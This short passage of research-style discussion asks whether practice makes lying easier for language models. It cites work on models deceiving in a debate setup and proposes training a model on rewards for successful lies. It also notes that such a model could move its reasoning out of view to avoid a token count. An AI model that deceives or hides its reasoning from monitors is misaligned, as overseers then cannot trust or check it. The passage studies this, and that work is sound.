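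Practice may affect how much effort lying takes. Morales and colleagues suggest that a model without training in honesty might lie with little effort. DeepMind's debate experiment didn't settle the question, because the models told to deceive gradually returned to correct answers before they could become practised at lying.

A direct test would be to reward a model for successful lies and count its reasoning tokens at each stage of training. A falling count would still be hard to interpret, because the model could learn to write less reasoning when it lies and do more of the computation internally.
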